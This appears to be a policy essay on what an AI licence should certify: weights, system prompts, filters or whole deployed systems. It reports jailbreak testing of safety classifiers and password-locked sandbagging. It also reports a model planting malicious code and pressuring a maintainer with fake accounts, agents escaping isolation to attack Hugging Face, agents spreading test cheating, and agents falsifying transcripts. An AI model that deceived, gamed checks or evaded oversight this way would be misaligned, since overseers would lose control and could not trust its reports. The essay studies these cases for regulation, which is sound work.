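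Testers also can't try every setting, so the highest score they find may be below the true maximum. A new scaffold could raise the score after approval, which is one reason for Salvador's periodic retesting. Salvador also cites research showing that a developer could deliberately hide a model's abilities by training it to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An agency with full access could run more thorough tests, but a low score would still be weaker evidence than a high one, because a single success shows that the model can do the task.

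Worst-case testing has a serious drawback even when it works perfectly, because it rejects any model that is safe only behind safeguards. Suppose Larch could give substantial help with a biological weapon, but the filters in Larch Chat reliably blocked that help. Larch would fail the test, and the public would lose an assistant that was safe as the developer ran it. A regulator that judged only weights would also have to approve both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos or neither, because they share the same weights. To treat them differently, it would have to include the safeguards in the certificate.

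## Why include the system prompt and safeguards?

A certificate that included the safeguards would cover the package that a developer controls and serves: the weights, the developer's own system prompt, its filters and monitoring, and its rules on who gets access. That package is almost the whole product for Larch Chat, but not for Larch Code. The case for certifying the package is that people use the weights only as part of a package, and a developer can change how its product behaves without changing the weights.

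### The Grok incidents

The best-known examples come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to users on the social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's Igor Babuschkin, who blamed a former OpenAI employee and said the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out.

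On May 14, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement published by IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the edit bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

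Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI had edited its published instructions for Grok over the July 4 weekend. One new line told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Another told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI attributed the posts to a software update late on July 7 that brought discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In its apology, quoted by Wccftech, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

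These incidents are only rough evidence. The bad behaviour followed a change in the instructions, but xAI had a reason to blame an edit rather than its model, and it didn't publish a test of the same weights with and without the edit. Czopek (2025) thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too (*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Another model might have ignored the same instructions. Neither a prompt nor a set of weights predicts the result alone, which is a reason to test them together. If xAI's account is right, an approval covering only Grok's weights would have stayed valid through all three incidents.

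The July incident also shows that a certificate would have to cover the complete instructions that reach the model after the software has assembled them, not just a prompt file. By xAI's account, the harmful instructions came from old code upstream of the bot.

A Chinese court drew a similar distinction in a case about the app AlienChat, described by Sun and colleagues. It convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material and placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, because components they had added to the system had led the model to produce that material.

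### One set of weights, several packages

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two packages built on the same weights. When Anthropic launched them in June 2026, it also planned a third package for biology researchers, which would remove Fable's biology and chemistry safeguards but keep its cybersecurity safeguards. A regulator that approved each package separately could open one to the public, restrict the others to vetted organisations, and set different conditions for each.

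Even the name "Fable 5" doesn't identify a single package, because what happens after a filter triggers depends on how the customer reaches the model. According to the system card Anthropic published in June, Anthropic's own apps automatically send the request to the latest Claude Opus model and notify the user, while the API has no automatic fallback by default.

The fallback model needs testing too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A certificate that listed only Fable's weights and filters would have left out that part of the product.

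Safeguards can also alter the model's own computation. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests to help develop frontier AI models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic might rewrite the prompt, use "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes methods like LoRA). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, a fine-tuned adapter is part of the model, so some customers could have received a different model without knowing it. Two days after launch, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback.

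### What filters change

Comparing Fable with Mythos also gives some idea of how effective the filters are. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on evaluations of skills such as exploit development. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to block requests instead of passing them to Opus, its classifiers prevented any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it measures protection only against undisguised requests.

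Other tests used jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours, an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. In an external partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial session.

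In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, added two filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's message, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. They then tested the model with and without the filters on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts.

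| Measure | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

A public challenge then showed the limits of testing with a fixed set of attacks. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

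*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a single filter that read every exchange in full. A small filter reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more computing power. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Some of its filters are "probes", which read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe trained on one version of Larch might fail on the next, because retraining can change what that activity means. Regulators would therefore have good reason to approve such a filter only for use with particular weights.

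Whether an ordinary filter is adequate also depends on the weights, because a filter that is strict enough for one model may be too permissive for a more capable one. Anthropic's September system card reports that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, which means blocking more requests that are probably harmless.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

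In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

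The test covers the Mythos 5 weights in a particular test environment, without those safeguards. It would count heavily against a licence for the weights, because it shows what the model may attempt when nothing stops it. It is also relevant to the Mythos package, because Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for its vetted partners too, although they may use the model with other tools and monitoring.

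The result is much weaker evidence about Fable 5. Fable's classifiers might have caught the malicious code and, in Anthropic's apps, sent the request to Opus. They might also have missed the fake accounts, which don't look much like hacking. AISI would have to repeat the test on Fable to find out. When Anthropic launched the two models, it reasoned that Fable would be about as aligned as Mythos because they share the same underlying model. That is a reasonable inference about what the model attempts, but it doesn't show how much of it the safeguards stop.

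A regulator could require one test without safeguards, to show how much depends on the filters, and another with them on, to show whether the filters work. Each result would need a record of which safeguards were on. Otherwise, a company could cite a test of one combination of model and safeguards in an application for another.

### How the EU treats safeguards

The EU AI Act places its systemic-risk duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, but its Code of Practice accepts safeguards outside the model as a way to meet them. Providers can voluntarily follow the Code, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance. Measure 5.1 of its safety and security chapter calls for appropriate safety mitigations. Its examples include methods that change the weights, such as filtering the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests, and methods that don't, such as filtering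 inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users. Larch's developer could therefore use an external filter to address a risk that comes from the model.

Under Measure 5.1, the mitigations must also withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks, and suit how the provider releases the model. A filter on the provider's servers would therefore do little to satisfy the measure unless the provider hosted the model.

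The Code doesn't approve models, but a licensing authority that followed it would have to list in the certificate any safeguard it relied on, either as part of the approved artifact or as a condition of use. If Larch were acceptable only because a filter kept it from helping with weapons, and the certificate named only the weights, the developer could switch off the filter and keep the approval.

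### Problems with approving the package

Copying a model's weights doesn't copy its safeguards, so this kind of approval depends on the developer keeping the files secure. A change to the package can also fail to fix a problem in the weights. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI got the service reinstated after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, where disclosures would not remove it.

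Another difficulty is how often packages change. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards at least three times in its first two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Visible fallback replaced hidden limits on frontier AI development | Users could see when the safeguard applied |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocked a known bypass in over 99% of cases, but flagged more harmless coding requests |
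| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks |

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for the August change, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. By then, the fallback model had changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A licence that approved a fallback to "the most recent Claude Opus model" would have approved Opus 5 before the regulator could test it.

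Customers who use a model through its API write their own system prompts. Anthropic's June system card reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models in some respects, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely addressed this. A company that used the API for a companionship app wouldn't get that protection unless it wrote similar instructions. Approval of the claude.ai package would therefore be poor evidence about the app.

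For API customers, the regulator could approve the weights and the developer's filters but let customers change the prompt, as aviation rules do with user-modifiable software. This is more plausible when the safeguards are filters than when they are safety instructions in the prompt, because a filter is usually a separate model whose rules a customer can't rewrite by editing the main model's prompt. An odd prompt might still produce text that the filter doesn't recognise as dangerous, so the developer would have to test the filters with both ordinary and hostile customer prompts.

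Publishing the approved package could help attackers, because a full list of a filter's rules would show them where to look for gaps. But users caught xAI's February edit only because the company left its prompts open to the public. A regulator could keep the full text and publish only a hash, which would reveal that a prompt had changed without revealing the wording, though the public couldn't tell from a hash whether an instruction is biased. It may make sense to publish general instructions on conduct while keeping the details of weapons filters confidential.

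### Exact text or required performance

A certificate could fix the exact prompt text and filter versions, or it could require the package to perform at a certain level and let the developer choose the wording. China's filing rules already do both by requiring a keyword list, which forms part of the filter, and setting a minimum refusal rate, which is a performance requirement.

Certifying the exact text of the system prompt makes the licence easier to enforce, because any unauthorised edit is a breach even if nobody has thought to test for its effects. The May change to Grok's prompt concerned one political topic, so tests on weapons or self-harm could have missed it, but a comparison with the approved prompt would have found it immediately. The disadvantage is that correcting a spelling mistake is also a breach unless the rules on later edits exempt it.

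Matching the approved text also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards still work. Within three days of Fable 5's release, the US government had learned of the bypass found by researchers at Amazon. The weakness was in the safeguards as Anthropic had released them, so an inspector comparing versions could have found no differences. A strict exact-text rule would then have slowed the repair, because Anthropic would have had to leave the weakness open or keep the product offline until the regulator approved a new classifier.

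A performance requirement would let the developer fix the filter immediately, but it needs at least two limits. The regulator would set a maximum rate of successful attacks and a maximum rate of false refusals, since a filter that blocked everything would meet the first limit easily. The number of tests matters too. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. If every test attack fails, it needs *n* attacks such that

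0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 299. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995. The calculation assumes that the test attacks are a random sample of those the product will face. Real attackers study the filter and repeat whatever works, so the regulator would have to keep adding new attacks and keep some of them secret.

A success rate also treats every attack as equally serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit.

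Anthropic was judging a weakness in its own product, but officials at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to the company, found both extremely strong. The government had nevertheless imposed export controls because of the bypass. As Anthropic points out, governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act. A performance condition would have to set that standard in advance, including how serious a jailbreak must be before the developer has to withdraw the product.

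## Why include tools, scaffolding and the setting of use?

An approval covering only Larch, its system prompt and its filters would leave out the tools in a product such as Larch Code, its users, what they use it for and what happens to its output. The argument for including these comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complex systems run partly by software.

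### Safety as a property of the system

The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though none of its parts had failed, as Nancy Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The spacecraft's legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal, but the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their own requirements, so an inspector who certified them separately would have approved both.

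Leveson separates reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even though the brakes work reliably. A system can also be safe despite having an unreliable part. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. Wrong forecasts are usually acceptable because live measurements can correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

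A change of setting can also contribute to an accident. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, a Belgian port outside its normal route, and 193 people died. The loading ramp there didn't suit the ship, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ship then sailed with its bow doors open, fast and in shallow water. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed safely with its doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made sensible decisions given what they knew, but they hadn't seen how those decisions would combine.

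In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe applies these lessons to AI. Developers of crime-prediction software can correct a measured bias in its outputs. But if the police respond to its predictions by making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, those arrests enter the next training set and the bias returns. Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system. Many fell deep into debt. The harm from a wrong classification depended on how officials used it and whether the family could contest it, neither of which was part of the model.

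In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about deliberate misuse. A phishing email may tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. It can match an honest email word for word, because the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to biological weapons too, since most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work.

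### Does this rule out approving models?

Dobbe concludes that "AI models cannot be safe in isolation". If that is right, a regulator would be wrong to certify Larch's weights as safe, but it could still approve them as one part of a system. Dobbe wants engineers to set safety goals for the whole system and translate them into requirements on its parts, including the model. A regulator can test the model against those requirements, as the FAA does with aircraft engines, without treating the result as proof that the whole system is safe.

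Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some testing of the model itself. They write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and cheating on tests. Even for misuse they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They would keep adversarial testing, but mainly as an early warning of what attackers can do. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful.

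The argument is much more useful for identifying which dangers can be settled by testing the weights. If a model can design a working weapon, that ability is dangerous in almost any product, so testing the weights makes sense. The same test would reveal little about phishing, because the danger depends on who receives the email and where its links lead. The biological example falls between the two. Single questions about growing cells are innocent, but the ability to guide a novice through the entire process would be worth measuring before anyone decided where the model would be used.

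Dobbe's argument creates a bigger difficulty for general-purpose models. If the requirements on a model must come from the system it will belong to, nobody can write a full set of requirements for Larch before knowing its uses. Dobbe would accept this and avoid general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings, using simpler models that engineers can analyse instead. A regulator who allowed such uses anyway would have to examine the particular system the model belongs to.

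### The same weights in different scaffolds

How much an approval of the weights leaves open depends on how far behaviour changes when the weights stay the same. An early attempt to measure this came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed improvements that developers make after the main training run and converted each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". Suppose a model trained with computing power C reaches a certain score with the help of a new technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach the same score. The gain is then

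C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute. Most of the techniques exceeded that.

| Technique | Gain on selected tests | Cost of running the model | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | Unchanged | Yes, slightly |
| Asking the model to think step by step | More than 9 | 10 times higher | No |
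| An agent scaffold with memory and search | More than 10 | About 80 times higher | No |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a trained checker choose | More than 26 | 200 times higher | No, but it adds the checker |

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to certain tasks, whereas more training usually improves performance on all of them. But the last three rows show that someone with the same weights and more money to spend on each answer could get a much more capable product. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", under which protective measures should start before a model reaches the level known to be dangerous, because later techniques might raise its abilities further.

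More recent comparisons keep the model fixed and change only the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the SWE-bench software repair test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of almost 30 percentage points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. When teams resubmitted the same model and scaffold later, the median range was 5.4 points, so chance and small revisions explain only part of the difference. In a statistical fit, scaffolds had a range of 37.6 points and models a range of 47.9. However, these results come from leaderboard entries by different teams on different dates, not from a controlled experiment.

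Scaffolds also changed scores in other coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, and nearly 48 points for one model on a smaller test. The evidence is more limited for customer service, which is closer to what Larch Claims does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated retail tasks. Changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's result by up to four tasks, but random variation between runs could account for about two.

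A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds but behave differently in each. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench, the research-reproduction test, in two scaffolds, but in each it solved six of the 39 tasks that it failed in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 also found its answers differently, reading them from an image of a chart in 31% of runs in one scaffold but only 3% in another. Approving one scaffold because of its overall score would therefore give a regulator poor evidence about which mistakes the model would make in another.

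The scaffold doesn't always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks under the same rules, and found that the scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Even so, a product with a fixed token budget could get about twice as much work from Kimi K3 by switching from the second scaffold to the first. How much a per-task compute limit restricts an agent therefore depends on the scaffold it runs in.

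All these tests measure skill at ordinary work, and a scaffold that improves coding might not make an agent any more dangerous. But a regulator that set a maximum score for hacking ability would face the same variation, and a 15-point difference could decide whether a product passed. To approve the weights alone, the regulator would have to guess how much a better scaffold might add to the score and leave a buffer. If the certificate named the scaffold and budget, the regulator could measure the actual combination.

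### Many agents at once

Some behaviour appears only when many copies of a model can interact. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and an outside researcher examined the records at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

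Testing one agent at a time would have missed this cooperation, though it might have revealed the tendency behind it. Many of the agents had been given an impossible task by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly other agents influenced them. There were also so many records that METR had to analyse them with AI tools, which often made mistakes.

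Vaid (2026) provides clearer evidence of influence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

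When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed the code their teammates had submitted and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the file.

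Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

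All the agents used released models with fixed weights, so a licence for those weights would have covered both the agents that cheated and those that didn't. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. That may not hold for every setting or version. Hu and colleagues (2026), whom Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all of one kind, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. The results support testing a model in groups if a company plans to use it that way, but they can't show how often cheating would start in ordinary products.

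### Memory and permissions

Memory can carry a bad habit from one task to the next. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. Recording only that an agent "has memory" would therefore miss the difference between keeping the whole conversation and keeping only notes.

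Written notes can also do harm. In *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, The Next Web describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to cheat and saved it in its memory for future runs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there instead. A company that tested the agents with an empty library would have tested a different product from the one running hours later.

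An agent's permissions determine how much damage a mistake or an attack can do. Nannini and colleagues list typical tasks for a customer service agent, which range from searching a knowledge base to issuing refunds. An agent that misreads a complaint does little harm if it can only draft a reply, but it can lose money if it can also issue refunds. They also stress that permissions should be enforced by software outside the language model. For example, a payment system that rejects payments above €500 works even if an attacker has taken control of the agent, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it.

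### Too many combinations

The main objection to approving deployed systems is that there are too many of them and they change too often. Take the customer service agent that Nannini and colleagues describe, which connects to customer records, a ticketing system, a payment service, email or chat, and a knowledge base. Suppose its developer can give it no access, read-only access or full access to each of these five. The developer can also choose one of four scaffolds and one of three computing budgets, and turn memory on or off. The number of possible products is

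3⁵ × 4 × 3 × 2 = 5,832.

At one test a day, a regulator would need 16 years to examine all the combinations. Adding a fifth scaffold would create 1,458 more, and a second version of the model would double the total. Testing each option separately would take only 24 tests (15 for the access levels and nine for the other choices), but it could miss failures that occur only when options are combined, as testing did with the Mars Polar Lander.

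A company needs approval only for the combinations it uses, so the count exaggerates the burden on any one applicant. It is closer to the burden across a whole market, where thousands of companies choose different combinations and keep revising them. Licence amendments were already a burden at the Vogtle nuclear plant, where the design changed less often. Small companies would suffer most, because they would pay for a full examination of a product with few customers.

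### Operating limits for an AI agent

A regulator can avoid this by approving a range of conditions instead of a single configuration. McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers assess a self-driving car within an operational design domain, which specifies conditions such as road layout, speed limits and weather, instead of testing it on every street it will use. McDermid and colleagues contrast this with most safety work on frontier models, which looks for dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

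What an AI agent can reach and do is its equivalent of roads and weather. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The evidence on scaffolds, memory and groups of agents suggests further entries. The table gives invented limits for two Larch products.

| Subject of the limit | Larch Claims | Larch Code |
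|---|---|---|
| Purpose and people affected | Questions from existing policyholders | Programmers working on their employer's code |
| Actions | Draft letters and propose payments | Edit files and run commands on an isolated machine |
| Connected systems | Claims database and email | One code repository and a list of approved websites |
| Data | Records of the customer who is asking | No passwords or customer records |
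| Memory | Notes on the current claim only | Nothing kept between tasks |
| Computing per task | 200,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
| Other agents | None | Up to four, through one recorded channel |
| Human control | An employee approves every payment | A programmer reviews code before release |
| Response at a limit | Transfer to an employee | Stop and save the work |

Within these limits, the insurer could reword its letters or replace its database software without creating a new certified artifact. Limits can also make up for context the model lacks. If Larch Claims can send email only to existing policyholders, with links only to the insurer's website, it is of little use for phishing, even if the model would not recognise a phishing request.

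The regulator would still need evidence that the product is safe throughout the range. Testing only the most permissive version, with every allowed tool and the largest budget, is reasonable for some dangers, such as how much money an agent could lose, but narrower versions can be less safe in other ways. Removing a tool may make a task impossible, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident usually started looking for ways to cheat because a task was impossible. Cutting a channel between agents could also block the warnings that reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments. A sensible test plan would therefore also sample narrower versions, including some in which the agent can't finish its work.

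Limits also have to work in practice. In 2016, a Tesla using the Autopilot feature hit a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe recounts that US investigators found the system couldn't recognise a truck crossing its path. They also found that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Dobbe suggests either making the system detect such predictable hazards or restricting it to situations where its errors can't be dangerous. An AI agent would have the same weakness if a condition on its use existed only in a manual or a system prompt.

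The agent must also be unable to tamper with the software that enforces its limits. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If a certificate for Larch Code relied on records that the agent could edit, the operator might not know when the agent had exceeded its limits.

Operating limits are least effective when an agent deals with other companies' agents. The insurer can decide how many copies of Larch Claims share a file, but it can't control a repair garage's agent that sends in estimates. The insurer could limit Larch Claims to reading those estimates and require an employee to check the large ones. But if most of the messages Larch Claims received came from such agents, the regulator would have to test it alongside them, even though the garages could replace them the next day.

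## When does a change call for a new approval?

Within weeks of getting approval for Larch, its developer will want to edit prompts, retrain filters and add tools. Sending every edit back to the regulator would stop most of this work, but if the developer could change anything freely, the approval would soon no longer match the product. Aviation and nuclear regulators sort changes by their expected effect on safety. For AI, lawmakers and researchers have proposed tests based on the computing power behind a change, its effect on legal compliance or purpose, the behaviour that testers measure afterwards, or whether the regulator agreed to it in advance.

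### Counting the computing power

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

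A modifier often doesn't know how much computing power the original model took to train. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This substitute limit can be much stricter. If Larch took 10²⁶ operations to train, a company that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ on its own version, but the substitute limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁴.

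The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power. It admits that few modifications may reach a third of the original model's training compute today, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A company whose modification reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes and the training data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, so the company must also notify the Commission and manage that risk.

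The guidelines treat later training by the original developer differently. A model begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and anything the developer trains from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. Developers compress models, merge them and train one to imitate another, and the Commission found it hard to say when the result is a different model.

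Treating everything trained from the same run as one model suits the EU's duties, because the developer has to update its documents and reassess systemic risk throughout the model's life anyway. It would be a poor rule for a licence, because the developer could train Larch to write malware after the regulator's tests and keep the licence.

Computing power is also a poor guide to how far a model's conduct changes. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, on data that gave it a hidden preference for pandas. The preference rose sharply, to 63.4%, although searching the data by keyword or meaning had given no warning. The researchers also timed the tuning of two smaller models. The slowest run took 7,371 seconds on one A100, a common AI chip that can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision normally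 used for training. That run therefore took no more than

7,371 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The lower of the Commission's substitute thresholds is more than 14,000 times as high, and it would still be about 1,400 times as high even if the 32-billion-parameter model needed ten times as long.

The gap would be wider for Larch. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If Larch has 200 billion parameters and the insurer trains its adapter on 100 million tokens of letters, the training takes about

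6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

The insurer would need about 28 trillion tokens to reach a third of 10²⁶. A far smaller set of letters could teach Larch Claims to discourage valid claims, which, unlike a liking for pandas, would be harmful.

Any fixed line also gives companies a reason to design around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Chrysler imported a small vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. A company near the one-third line could split a large modification into several smaller ones, unless the regulator added them together.

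### Compliance and purpose

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", regardless of how much work the change took, because the result is legally a new system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider.

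The Act is less clear about how certain the effect must be. Article 3(23) applies when compliance "is affected", but Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Suppose a company wants to move its recruitment agent, which the Act would class as high-risk, from one version of Larch to the next. Under the recital's wording, the company would almost certainly need a new assessment, because nobody could rule out an effect in advance. Under the article's wording, it could first test whether the new version affects compliance. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it.

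The Act also doesn't specify whether the effect has to be harmful. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, compares the Act with the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which an unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A better filter would clearly not count under that rule, but under the AI Act a cautious lawyer might still ask whether the filter had "affected" compliance.

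The type of change alone doesn't determine whether a new approval is needed. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) sort common changes by the articles of the Act that apply to them. An upgrade to a software library, for example, may need only an entry in the technical documentation, but it can require a new assessment if it affects compliance.

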